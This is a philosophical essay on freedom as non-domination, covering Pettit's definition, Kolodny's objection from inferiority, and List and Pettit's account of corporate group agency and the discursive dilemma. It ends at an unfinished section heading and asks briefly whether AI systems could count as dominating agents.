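# Can Corporations and AI Systems Dominate? Non-Human Power in the Theory of Freedom as Non-Domination

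## Freedom as non-domination and the question of who can dominate

Freedom as non-domination is the view that a person is free when nobody has uncontrolled power over them. It is the central idea of republicanism, a tradition of political thought that runs from ancient Rome through the Italian city-republics to the revolutions of England, America and France. The Romans used the word *dominatio* for a master's relation to a slave. Its opposite was the status of the *liber*, the free person, who could make his own choices in a standard range of matters regardless of what anyone else wanted. In the late twentieth century, the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived this contrast, and Pettit used it to build a theory of what laws and governments are for. In that theory, a person is dominated when they are exposed to another's power to interfere in their choices and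 do not control that power, even if it is never used.

The Roman master was an identifiable person. A modern employee may work for a company, owe money to a bank and look for her next job in a market, and it is much less obvious which of these could be a master. Understanding why the answer matters requires the theory first.

### The kind master

Suppose a slave has a master who never interferes, so the slave goes where he likes and says what he likes. The law still allows the master to interfere at any time. Republican theorists call this slave unfree because everything he does depends on the master's permission.

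The liberal philosopher Isaiah Berlin took freedom to be the absence of interference by other people. He pictured the options in a choice as doors, and held that a person is free in the choice when all the doors are open, including those she has no wish to use. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, accepts this picture but adds a doorkeeper. If a doorkeeper can shut any door at his own discretion, the person choosing depends on his will, even if he never shuts one. A kind master may leave all his slave's doors open while keeping the power to shut them, and on Berlin's theory it is hard to say what the slave lacks.

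Berlin's own argument for open doors supports the republican view. Thomas Hobbes held that an obstacle takes away freedom only if it blocks what a person wants to do. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Republicans make the same kind of objection to Berlin. If freedom is only non-interference, a slave could free himself by flattering his master until the master no longer wished to interfere. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017), a critique of the theory, quotes Pettit's answer that nobody becomes free "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet".

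Defenders of freedom as non-interference can reply that the likelihood of interference counts as well as the fact of it, and most masters are likely to interfere sooner or later. This accounts well enough for ordinary slavery but handles the kind master badly, because it implies that the kinder he is, the freer his slave becomes. An older reply, from the eighteenth-century moralist William Paley, is that republicans mistake the security of freedom for freedom itself. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy*, a conference paper, traces the dispute back to Paley and attributes a newer reply to the philosopher Ian Carter, that freedom as non-interference covers more than either its defenders or its republican critics have supposed. Such defenders also use the idea of "overall freedom", on which a penalty leaves an option open but removes the combination of taking the option and escaping the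 penalty.

Pettit accepts that Berlin's theory is a perfectly good theory of freedom in the ordinary sense of the word. He prefers his own because it picks out something that matters more to people and demands more of institutions. The example of the kind master therefore does not refute Berlin, but anyone who thinks the well-treated slave still has a complaint has reason to want a theory in which the slave can state it.

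### Pettit's definition, clause by clause

Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), gave the definition that Gädeke (2019), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, calls seminal. One party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. it has a "capacity to interfere" with what the other does;
2. it can use this capacity in an "arbitrary" way;
3. the interference would fall on "certain choices" open to the other.

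To interfere with someone is to remove, replace or misrepresent one of their options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates all three with a bicycle. Crushing the bicycle removes the option of riding it. Slashing a tyre replaces that option with a worse one, riding after a repair. Telling a gullible owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, also counts a credible threat to do any of these things as interference. A penalty replaces an option, because speaking one's mind is a different option from speaking one's mind and losing one's job. A reward normally does not interfere, because it adds an option that the person can turn down.

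Accidents do not count as domination. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, which applies the theory to algorithms, gives the example of a passenger who unknowingly takes someone else's favorite seat on the Metro. Illness and bad luck do not count by themselves either. They may leave a person unable to make a choice at all, but she is dominated only if they also leave her at the mercy of someone who can exploit her need, as they often do.

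According to Pettit, a dominator must be aware of its "capacity" to interfere. Someone who has the means to interfere with a neighbour but doesn't know it lacks that capacity, strictly speaking. But the person under the power may be unaware of it, or learn of it only years later. If Pettit is right, the definition excludes anything that cannot represent its own powers, which bears directly on whether a market could ever be a dominator.

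The word "arbitrary" has caused the most trouble. Many readers took it as a moral term, roughly "unjustified". Domination would then depend on a prior theory of which interference is justified, and a master with good enough reasons would not count as dominating anyone. Pettit says he meant the word descriptively, for a power that is unchecked, and he distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference. An earlier 1996 version of the definition, which Hamilton quotes, used the plainer phrase "with impunity and at will".

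The "certain choices" that republicans care about most are the basic liberties: speaking, associating, moving house, changing jobs, owning and trading things, and whatever else a person needs to live well in her society. The list varies with culture and technology, but it excludes choices such as where to sit in a café, where domination is hardly a public concern. On this view, a free person is someone who is protected in the basic liberties on equal terms with everyone else.

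In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit (2012) replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". As Simpson summarises the view, a person A is free in a choice to the extent that no other agent B has a power to interfere in it that A does not control. A controls B's power when B can use it only on terms A imposes, in a direction A has the influence to determine.

The standard example is a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and has her promise to return it only at a day's notice. When he asks for the key and she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice, but on his instructions, so she does not dominate him. If she keeps the key longer than a day, whether because he has annoyed her or for his own good, she does dominate him. A person can therefore suffer interference without domination, as the drinker does while his friend follows his instructions, or domination without interference,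 as the slave of the kind master does.

Republicans disagree about whether A must do the controlling. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, a reply to Simpson, report that some require A to have control directly or indirectly, while others accept control by people who make common cause with A, or by well-designed laws and constitutions. They find wide agreement that the protection must be robust, meaning that it must hold however B's or A's wishes might change.

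### Why unused power counts

Pettit discusses an employer who has the power to fire anyone who speaks out for or against the government, but who lets his staff say what they please at election time. According to Pettit, the staff have latitude but lack liberty, because whether they may speak still depends on the employer's will. This is true even if the employer is good-natured and principled, since he can act against his principles out of weakness or malice. In a passage of his 2012 book that Simpson quotes, Pettit concludes that domination can be contained only by "external checks", which are limits on power that do not depend on the power-holder's good will.

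The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that this view makes people unfree because of mere possibilities. Pettit replies that if it is possible *for* your employer to fire you, that is a present fact about him and your contract. Domination is only a possibility if it is merely possible *that* someone will one day acquire such a power over you. You may reasonably worry about that in proportion to how likely it is, but no one dominates you yet.

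The answer is sound, but it does not address another objection. Many harmless people already have the capacity to interfere with others. A gentle giant could overpower his neighbours, and a devoted nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. Marilyn Friedman, one of several critics whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, would therefore count only actual or attempted interference as domination. Republicans can reply that the relevant power is the power to interfere with impunity. The giant lacks that power if the police and his neighbours would hold him to account for an assault.

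That reply works less well for a case from Ian Shapiro. A playground bully could beat up any smaller child, but everyone knows that he beats up only black children. A republican has to say, awkwardly, that he dominates the white children too, and that the black children suffer something further which the word "domination" does not capture. But Friedman's alternative has a worse consequence. On her account, a wife who avoids her husband's violence by placating him or keeping out of his way would be free of domination for as long as she succeeded.

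### The state, private parties and the eyeball test

Republicans distinguish two kinds of domination. *Dominium* is domination by private parties, such as a husband, an employer or a creditor, and *imperium* is domination by the state. The remedy for *dominium* is mainly law. Criminal, labour and divorce law put external checks on private power, and public support keeps people from needing a patron. But a state with enough power to do this can also dominate people itself.

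On Pettit's account, the state avoids dominating its citizens (*imperium*) only if they share control equally over those in power. No citizen can ask for more than an equal share, because a larger one would give her power over the rest. A good king still dominates his subjects, as a kind master dominates his slaves, because they have no such control over him.

No law can make interference impossible, so republicans need some measure of how much protection is enough. Under Lovett and Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection when, by the most demanding local standards, they can look one another in the eye without any reason for fear or deference that comes from the other's power to interfere. The test depends on whether people have such a reason, not on how they feel, so a timid person with solid legal protection passes it and a slave fails it even if he is defiant. Pettit allows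 that people can pass despite large differences in wealth, provided that the rich cannot use their money to gain power over others' basic liberties.

### Who or what can hold the power

B dominates A to the extent that B has uncontrolled power to interfere in A's choices. This definition does not specify what B can be. The slave's master and the employer are only two of the possibilities.

The narrowest answer is that only individual humans can dominate. Kolodny comes closest to this position. He grants that a collective body can have a will, but he thinks that complaints about having a master are about ranking below another person, and that nobody can rank below a committee. A wider answer includes all agents, meaning anything that has goals, represents its surroundings and acts on both. Lovett and Pettit allow that individuals and suitably organised groups can dominate, which includes companies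 and states and could include an AI system if it qualified as an agent. The widest answer also includes structures, meaning the laws, norms, property rules and market pressures that determine what positions people can occupy and what they can do in them. Lovett and Pettit say that structures dominate only "in a derived sense", by helping agents to dominate, while several of their critics think that structures dominate outright.

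The choice among these answers affects what a person can complain about and to whom. Suppose a warehouse worker can lose her shifts without notice or reason. If only human beings dominate, her complaint is against the manager, and replacing the manager or limiting the manager's power more tightly would resolve it. If the company dominates her, a new manager would not end the domination, and she needs rights she can enforce against the company, such as protection from dismissal or a union. If the labour market dominates her, she still needs to find an employer even if the law strictly controls the company, so the remedy has to address property and income.

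Identifying a dominator differs from assigning blame. Pettit points out that a complaint may properly be addressed to a bystander, typically the state, that did not cause the problem but can fix it. Responsibility can also extend well beyond the dominator. Lovett and Pettit observe that northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped keep southern masters in power, and that employers who would not hire women made wives more dependent on their husbands. If only agents can dominate, all these people can still be held accountable, but there is no domination where no agent holds the power.

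## Must the dominator be a human being, an agent, or neither?

Pettit holds that the dominator must be an agent. He wrote in *Republicanism* that a dominating party "cannot just be a system or network or whatever", as quoted in Jaarte's *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*. The political theorist Frank Lovett also requires an agent. In his definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to be dominated is to stand in a certain relationship "with some other agent", or more simply "to have a master".

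Some critics call this account "dyadic" because it describes a relation between two parties. Lovett and Pettit reject the label if it means that a master's power does not depend on the society around him, a view they say no republican holds. Law and custom usually give the master his power, but on Lovett and Pettit's account, which critics call the facilitation view, this does not mean that law and custom themselves dominate.

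The argument for requiring an agent has three premises:

1. To be dominated is to be exposed to a power of interference that its holder can use at will.
2. Only something with a will can use a power at will.
3. Only agents have wills.

It follows that only agents dominate. Anyone who thinks a market can dominate will reject the first premise, and may fairly object that this premise builds the conclusion into the definition. Defenders of the agent requirement therefore need to explain why "domination" should be reserved for power that belongs to a will. They can appeal to the nature of complaints, to what is distinctive about depending on a will, or to the possibility of making a power-holder answer to the people it affects.

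### Complaints, wills and answers

Domination gives people a complaint against someone, and nobody has a complaint against a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly says that weather and disease dominate people only metaphorically, although other people often make the damage much worse.

The need for someone to complain to does not show that whatever holds the power must itself be an agent. Laws and markets, unlike the weather, result from what people do, so a complaint about them is also a complaint about human conduct, and the encyclopedia entry leaves open whether such a complaint needs a specific dominator. Pettit's point about bystanders further weakens the link between receiving the complaint and holding the power. If a new technology makes people's hard-earned skills worthless, they can complain to the state. A farmer whose fields flood every spring could likewise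 complain to a government that never built a levee, even though the flood is not an agent.

The appeal to wills is a stronger argument. Pettit treats another's power as a concern in itself, however unlikely its use. A storm is a concern only to the extent that it is likely, but a slave whose master will almost certainly leave him alone still needs the master's permission.

People under a master also have reason to flatter or appease him, because he has a will they can influence. A storm has no will, so flattering it achieves nothing. Sailors once made offerings to the sea because they thought a god ruled it. The eyeball test concerns reasons for fear or deference, and a storm can give people reason for fear but never for deference.

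The appeal to answerability starts from control, the republican remedy for domination. On Jaarte's summary of Pettit, people control someone's power over them only if they can force that person to treat their preferences and interests as limits when deliberating about whether to interfere. A storm does not deliberate, so people cannot control it in this sense, even if a levee holds back the water.

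Something that could never be made to answer to anyone would seem to be a more complete master, so it would be odd to conclude that it was no master at all. The argument survives only if "could answer" describes the kind of thing the power-holder is. An absolute monarch, unlike a storm, can take a demand into account even if nobody can enforce it.

### A storm, a tiger, a robber, a god and a committee

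Five cases show how far each consideration reaches.

| Case | Can people complain against it? | Does it have a will? | Can it take demands into account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | No | No | No |
| Tiger near a village | No, only against an owner or the authorities | In a thin sense | Barely; it may learn to avoid people |
| Robber | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| God | Yes | Yes | Yes, though nobody could enforce them |
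| Committee | Yes | Yes, if it is organised to decide | Yes |

The tiger is the hardest of these cases. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal across a range of circumstances, guided by its representations of them. A hunting tiger does this easily. It also affects the villagers' choices, since they stop using the forest path. But a dominator must know that it has the power to interfere, and the tiger probably does not. It may know that it can catch a villager, but it is much less likely to know that it can decide whether the villagers have a path to use. If so, the tiger does not dominate them, though a cleverer animal that understood this power would. And if a landlord keeps the tiger and lets it out when he is annoyed with his tenants, the landlord dominates them and the tiger is his instrument.

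The robber meets every condition in the table, yet republicans disagree about him. Pettit says that a mugger dominates his victim because he has power at that moment, even if he has little power in society generally. Gädeke disagrees, for reasons set out in Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (2025). It would be strange to say that an armed mugger in a park dominates everyone he could shoot, because his victim's situation differs from that of the other visitors. But if he dominates only the person he points the gun at, domination is no different from interference. Gädeke's solution is to ask where his power comes from. If passers-by would stop and punish him as soon as they appeared, his power is merely opportunistic and he does not dominate. If he is a man attacking a woman in a society whose norms favour men over women, his power is robust and he does. Both sides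 accept that the mugger is an agent, but they disagree about whether an agent's power must have social backing to count as domination.

A god who can do as it likes with human beings fits Pettit's definition of a dominator, because it has a will, it knows its own power, and nobody can check it. Latin-speaking Christians addressed God as *Dominus*, the word that slaves used for their masters. A good god would still dominate, just as a kind master does, and so would a benevolent machine with comparable power if the machine were an agent.

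Pettit's example of a committee is a local council that works out how best to reduce dangers on the roads, in schools and on the beach. The council would dominate the residents of one district if it had the power to discriminate against them, formally or informally, even if no single councillor had that power. List and Pettit's theory of group agency explains what a group must be like to count as an agent.

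Pettit then adds a simpler group, the life-savers whom the council hires for the weekend. They have ready plans for a few situations, such as a swimmer caught in a rip or suffering from cramp in deep water, but they would still dominate the beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. This is a change from 2019, when Lovett and Pettit held that teams lack the "enduring will" of a proper group agent and have at most an "episodic" one, limited to a few situations. In his 2026 paper Pettit sets aside the assumption that a will must range over open-ended circumstances. If he is right, even a quite limited agent can dominate others.

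### How much agency domination takes

Philosophers use "agent" for things of very different sophistication. Some agents only pursue goals. Others also respond to reasons, and some of those understand moral reasons and can be held responsible for what they do. A company or machine may be an agent in one of these senses but not another, so whether it can dominate may depend on which kind of agent a dominator must be.

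Republicans do not think a dominator has to be at fault. In Jaarte's example, a gentle giant near an unprotected village dominates the villagers without having done anything wrong. This counts against the strictest requirement on dominators, which seems to come from people's complaints. They resent a master, and resentment makes sense only towards something that could have known better.

The giant is innocent, but he is still the sort of being that could be guilty, so a critic could accept that example and still maintain that only morally responsible agents dominate. A better test is a seven-year-old king who has inherited absolute power and can have anyone jailed on a whim. He is too young to be responsible for how he uses this power, but his subjects are still at his mercy. Pettit's definition requires that the king can interfere at will and knows that he can, but not that he understands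 right and wrong. Likewise, a robber with no conscience dominates his victim as much as one who ignores his conscience.

Being answerable requires something in between, in that the king or the robber must be able to register that others want something from him and adjust what he does. This need not involve moral understanding, since threats and incentives are often enough. Pettit notes that rich people sometimes hold back because others would slight or ostracise them, a check that works only on people who care what others think. A company may be indifferent to contempt but sensitive to fines. What an agent responds to therefore strongly affects which external checks will work on it, though it has no obvious bearing on whether people need those checks.

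Of the three considerations, the appeal to wills best supports the view that a dominator must be an agent, and it requires only goal-directed behaviour and an awareness of one's own power. None of the three refers to human beings, and neither does Lovett and Pettit's formal definition. Anyone who holds that only human beings can be masters needs a different account of what is wrong with having a master.

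### Kolodny's objection to being an inferior

Niko Kolodny offers such an account in his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*. Its central idea, according to his short 2024 summary of the same title, is that people have a distinctive objection to being "set beneath another in a social hierarchy". He calls the corresponding value "noninferiority".

In a review of *The Pecking Order*, Wilson (2024) describes Kolodny's argument. People have claims on others to improve their situation, for instance by providing goods or safety, and claims against invasion of their bodies and perhaps their property. Even if an ideal state satisfied every claim of the first kind and used force only in justified defence, most people would still think that its power over them needed some special justification. Kolodny's explanation is that a state places some people above others.

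On this view, a hierarchy consists of inequalities in power, authority or regard, where regard means favourable treatment such as respect and courtesy. Many of these inequalities are harmless because something tempers them. A flight attendant can give a passenger orders, but only during the flight, and a teacher has authority over a student in only some matters. Slavery and caste are extreme cases where nothing tempers the inequality.

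According to Kolodny, a company cannot be anyone's superior in this sense, because it would be "a kind of category mistake", in a phrase that Pettit quotes, to rank an individual below a collective body. The idea is that only things of the same kind can be ranked against each other, and a citizen and a committee are different kinds of thing.

Kolodny's wording also excludes machines. *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (Kolodny 2022) describes the objection as one to inferiority "to another natural individual", and Icardi reads Kolodny as leaving out artificial entities as well as collective ones. But the charge of a category mistake is less convincing for machines. A single machine that gave orders and received deference would not be a collective, and people might well come to think of themselves as ranking below it. Only the word "natural" excludes it. Kolodny's suggested reason for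 caring about natural individuals in particular is that the dislike of inferiority descends from the pecking orders of other social animals. That may explain where the feeling came from, but it does not show that disliking inferiority to a machine would be a mistake.

On Kolodny's view, people who live under a powerful state or company still have a complaint, but against the human beings who run it. The state, he writes, "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". By the same reasoning, a complaint about a machine would be against whoever controlled it.

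Kolodny does not deny that a collective can dominate in Pettit's sense, and he accepts that being subject to "alien power" may be objectionable whether the power is natural or artificial. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, a reply to Icardi and other critics, Kolodny (2025) says that domination is hard to make sense of without "some person, group, or thing that dominates". He objects to putting domination at the centre of political philosophy. He thinks the idea of domination conflates a worry about invasion with a worry about rank. A company can invade people's rights but cannot outrank them, and once the two worries are separated, he sees little to object to in mere exposure to its will.

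### Pettit's reply

Pettit concedes that a person cannot be inferior to a company or a state, and that the two ideals therefore require different things of institutions. But he denies that this makes rank the more important complaint. Kolodny had argued that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" refer to subordination to another person. Pettit answers that in both etymology and ordinary use, "master" means someone with power over others. Masters usually rank higher once their power is public knowledge, but he thinks the people under them will complain first about being vulnerable to that power.

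Suppose a housing company can evict a tenant whenever it likes but has never evicted anyone. Eviction is unlikely, and the company does not outrank her. On Pettit's view, she still lives in her home by permission, just as she would if her landlord were one kindly man. Kolodny can reply that she is inferior to the directors, who have a say in her eviction that she lacks. This reply is reasonable, but it makes her complaint depend on facts about the directors, even though the threat to her home would be the same if they changed every week.

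Pettit's other main argument concerns goodwill. Kolodny holds that greater power amounts to subordination only if the parties register it in some way. The stronger party must exercise or endorse it, or the weaker must submit to it, for example by feeling fear or gratitude. In Pettit's example, the marriage of Torvald and Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, law and custom give the husband power over his wife. Pettit argues that if subordination were the problem, it would be enough for Torvald to have entirely good will and perhaps to regret his power, whereas republicans would insist on changing the law.

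The argument skips a step. By Pettit's own account of Kolodny, any one of the three responses is enough for subordination, so a kind Torvald would still subordinate Nora if she felt grateful for his restraint. The argument works only if Nora is also indifferent to his power. Kolodny's theory then implies that there is no subordination between them, even though the law still leaves Nora at Torvald's mercy, as in the case of the kind master's household.

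Kolodny also objects that if a group's will can dominate, domination is everywhere, because some group could always form and interfere. Pettit's answer is the same as for any power that nobody yet holds.

For most organisations, Kolodny's and Pettit's theories will identify the same cases, because when a company has power over people, some human beings usually have more influence over its decisions than those people do. The theories differ when no human being has that greater influence. If an artificial system decided who kept their homes and no human being could direct it, the people affected would be subject to alien power but have no superior on Kolodny's theory, whereas on Pettit's they would have a master, provided that the system was an agent.

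## How a corporation can be an agent: List and Pettit's theory

Pettit's reply to Kolodny assumes that a housing company can have a will of its own. If it can't, the tenant depends only on the people who run it. The fullest defence of this assumption is *Group Agency* (2011), which Pettit wrote with the philosopher Christian List. They argue that companies, courts, churches and states can be agents in their own right, with beliefs and goals that may differ from those of their members. But they think a company consists only of people and the way those people organise themselves. In *Group agency and social ontology*, a summary of the project, List calls the foundations of group agency "individualistic".

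### What makes something an agent

List and Pettit begin with a toy robot, which Pettit describes again in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*. The robot rolls around on a table and stands up any bottles that are lying on their sides. It sometimes goes after a photograph of a fallen bottle or knocks a real one off the table. But in normal conditions it does the job reliably, so it is natural to describe it as wanting the bottles upright and noticing when they are not.

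The general definition, which List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out, has three conditions. An intentional agent has:

1. states that represent how things are (its "beliefs");
2. states that set how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals");
3. a capacity to act on its surroundings, pursuing those goals in the light of those beliefs.

A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to fetch it meets all three conditions. None of them requires a brain or conscious experience. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, allows that even a thermostat can meet them, because it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating to reach it. Pettit requires slightly more. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), he denies that a sunflower is an agent, although it tracks the sun reliably, because an agent must be able to adapt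 its behaviour to quite different circumstances.

To find out whether something has such states, List and Pettit use a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We take the "intentional stance" towards a thing when we assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. If this predicts its behaviour better than any other method, the thing is an agent. A chess computer passes the test because we can guess its next move by asking what a good player would do, but a volcano fails because physics predicts its behaviour better.

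### How a company meets the conditions

Suppose a bakery chain's board decides to expand. Its finance committee reports that sales are rising in the north, so its managers lease shops there. The board's decision gives the company a goal, the committee's report gives it a picture of the market, and the leases are its action. If the committee had reported falling sales, the managers would have stopped looking for shops. That would still be true if every director and manager had since been replaced. Pettit puts great weight on this disposition to adjust to new information, and attributes it to the company's decision-making structure.

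The members also have to go along with what the structure requires. Bees form something like a group agent by instinct, but according to Pettit, humans form one only by knowingly playing their parts. They need not play them freely. Workers who take a job to avoid starvation still help make up the company, even if they resent the work.

A company can also speak for itself, which neither the robot nor the bees can do. It authorises certain people to state its views and intentions, and their words bind it. Pettit points out that if its officers sign a loan agreement, shareholders cannot later claim that the company never meant to repay. The officers formed that intention on the company's behalf by signing, so they could not have misread it, as I might misread a friend's intention when reporting it. Pettit calls agents that can commit themselves in this way "conversable", and he thinks companies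 need this ability because nobody would lend to or trade with them otherwise.

Some philosophers think this approach sets the standard for agency too low. Pauer-Studer, in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), argues that the functional definition explains the robot's movements but doesn't make it an agent "in the full sense", since it has beliefs and desires only metaphorically. She may be right about the robot, but a company can give reasons for what it does, revise its plans when someone shows that the reasons are bad, and make promises. Anyone who denies that a company is an agent therefore needs an argument beyond the one against the robot. They could argue that companies aren't conscious, and List agrees that they aren't, but the case for requiring a dominator to be an agent never depended on consciousness.

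### The discursive dilemma

A company needs a way to settle what its spokespeople will say. Thomas Hobbes thought one person could decide for everyone. Pettit accepts that this can work, but concedes that the result may be only an individual with many helpers rather than a group agent. Hobbes also thought a group could follow the majority of its members on every issue, and List and Pettit's main technical result concerns this proposal.

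Suppose a company's board of three directors is considering a new product. Let *p* be "the product is safe" and *q* be "the product will sell". The company's policy is to launch a product only if both are true.

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent. But a majority thinks the product is safe, a majority thinks it will sell, and a majority denies that both are true. If the board adopts all three majority views, it contradicts itself and has no coherent answer on whether to launch.

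Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed in courts with several judges. The dilemma is that a board that follows its members' votes on each issue cannot be sure of being rational as a group.

### The impossibility theorem

It would be natural to blame majority voting and look for a better rule, such as requiring two-thirds or giving the chair a casting vote when there is a tie. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002), proved that no such adjustment solves the general problem. Their theorem concerns rules that take the members' judgments on a set of connected propositions and turn them into judgments for the group. It imposes four conditions on such a rule:

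- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of judgments the members might hold, as long as each member is individually consistent and takes a view on every proposition.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgments, so swapping two members' judgments leaves the result unchanged.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and the same pattern of support produces the same result for every proposition.
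- Collective rationality: the group takes a view on every proposition, and its views are consistent.

If a group has at least two members and judges two independent propositions and their conjunction, no rule satisfies all four conditions.

The board of three shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the board accepts a proposition depends only on how many votes it gets, and that the same number of votes has the same effect for every proposition. Two directors accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept that *p* and *q* are not both true. If two votes are enough, the board contradicts itself by accepting all three propositions. If two votes are not enough, the board does not accept *p*. Since it must take a view, it accepts "not *p*", which has only C's vote. One vote is then enough, so the board also accepts "*p* and *q*", which has only A's vote and contradicts "not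 *p*".

A larger board has the same problem. On a board of five, two directors might accept both propositions, one only *p*, one only *q*, and one neither. Then *p*, *q* and the denial of their conjunction each have three votes, and the same argument applies. An even number of directors makes the problem worse, because half of them may accept *p* while the other half reject it. A rule that depends only on the number of votes on each side must then accept both *p* and its negation, or neither.

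List and Pettit compare the result with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed that no rule meeting a few modest conditions can always combine individual rankings of three or more options into a coherent group ranking. List and Pettit's result concerns beliefs rather than preferences, and a company needs both to be coherent if it is to act as one agent.

### How groups escape

A group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of the four conditions. It could give up universal domain and hope that its members never hold a combination of opinions that produces an inconsistent result. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that this hope is sometimes reasonable. Majority voting stays consistent if the members can be ordered in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who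 reject it. Directors who differ only in how cautious they are might fit such an order. Directors A, B and C cannot be ordered this way, and a company has no guarantee that its board can be.

Making one director a dictator guarantees consistency but gives up anonymity, and the company then has no views of its own. Requiring unanimity gives up the demand that the group take a view on everything. Our board would then have no opinion about whether the product is safe, whether it will sell, or whether both are true, and a company with no opinion on anything its directors disputed could do very little.

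The remaining option is to give up systematicity and treat some propositions differently from others. Under a "premise-based procedure", the board votes on *p* and on *q* and then draws the conclusion, whatever the directors think of it. Here it would launch the product, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Under a "conclusion-based procedure", the board votes on the conjunction first and adjusts its other judgments to fit. It would then reject the product, but the procedure does not settle whether the reason is safety or sales. Moen explains in *Redundant Group Agency* (2019) that this makes the procedure a poor basis for agency, because an agent should be able to give reasons for its decisions.

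Instead of a mechanical rule, a company can use the "straw-vote procedure" that Pettit describes. The members vote on each issue in turn and check whether the latest result is consistent with the earlier ones. If it isn't, they discuss which vote to overturn. Our directors might decide that the product isn't safe after all, that it won't sell, or that they should launch it. If nobody will give way, the board fails as a group agent and may have to dissolve.

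Under all these procedures, the group sometimes holds a view that most of its members reject, and it can even hold one that all of them reject. List gives the example of three judges who must decide whether someone is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if he did what he is accused of, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge thinks that a different one of these conditions isn't met and that the other two are, so every judge thinks he isn't liable. But two of the three judges accept each condition, so a court that follows the premise-based procedure finds him liable.

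Something similar can happen in companies that divide decisions by expertise, as Moen shows with an example from Franz Dietrich and List. Suppose a company's engineers decide whether a design meets the standard, and its lawyers decide whether meeting the standard is enough to permit a sale. The engineers all think that the design meets the standard but that this isn't enough. The lawyers all think that meeting the standard would be enough but that the design falls short. The company accepts each department's answer to its own question and concludes that it may sell the design, though nobody in either department believes this.

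Asking a company's members what they think about a question is therefore not enough to discover the company's view on it. The same directors, with the same opinions, approve a launch under one procedure and reject it under another. But someone who knew the procedure and every member's opinions on every question could still work out what the company would conclude. List accepts that everything a group does depends on what its members do, and he compares this to the way a person's actions depend on her muscles and visual cortex, which contribute to her actions but are not the agent that performs them.

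The theorem refutes one argument against companies being agents, namely that a group's view is just a count of its members' views, but it does not prove that companies are agents.

List uses the same point to explain how a company can be responsible for harm when its members are not, or are less so. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but no individual bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the disaster. List warns that a lack of guilty individuals does not by itself show that the company was guilty, since there may be nobody to blame, as in a freak stampede. To be responsible, a company must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and act on that judgment. It also needs the relevant information and enough control over what it does. Whether a company meets these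 conditions depends on how it makes decisions, and List suggests that the law should refuse licences for high-stakes work to companies that fail to meet them.

### The argument from explanation

List's positive argument that group agents are real appeals to the social sciences. It has two premises:

1. We cannot make sense of how certain organised groups behave unless we treat them as intentional agents.
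2. If we cannot explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property.

He concludes that we have a provisional reason to believe that these groups really are intentional agents.

To support the first premise, List points out that economists explain what firms do by assuming that they pursue profit based on their beliefs about the market. Many scholars of international relations treated the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in the same way. He adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a self-interested, calculating agent better than any human being does. The second premise is a general view about what exists. We believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because physics cannot do without them, and List thinks we should accept the entities that economics posits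 on the same grounds, at least until someone finds a specific reason not to.

The second premise is fairly safe because the justification is only provisional. The first is more open to doubt, since an explanation can be convenient without being indispensable. For example, Dennett thinks the intentional stance works on plants that "want" to blossom in spring, but few people conclude that plants are agents.

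Moen attacks the first premise. He imagines a political party whose members all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two-thirds of them oppose a policy of cutting emissions, and they know that the party will derive its position on the policy from its votes on the reasons for it. To defeat the policy, they vote that greenhouse gases do *not* cause warming. The party now officially denies something that all its members believe and all the evidence supports. Moen argues that we can't explain this by treating the party as a rational agent that responds to evidence, but that we can easily explain it by the members' strategic voting.

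List and Pettit foresaw the difficulty. They say a well-designed group gives its members reason to vote honestly, or encourages them to care about getting the reasons right as well as about the outcome. Moen answers that nobody knows how to guarantee this, and that List and Pettit themselves want a theory that works for real people, who vote strategically when it suits them.

Moen's example is less damaging than he thinks. It's easy to understand why a party that opposes emission cuts would deny the science, because individuals also deny inconvenient facts. Moen considers this parallel, and imagines a woman named Linda who denies the evidence because she wants to go on consuming as before. He replies that Linda doesn't contain smaller agents plotting to control what she believes. But Dennett's test is only whether we can predict and explain how something behaves. If we can call Linda an agent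 with a motivated belief on that test, we should be able to say the same of the party, whatever goes on inside it. Moen's argument does show that agency can break down. If a company's departments routinely lie to each other to get their way, its conduct may be so erratic that we do better to treat it as a set of competing people.

### Is corporate agency a fiction?

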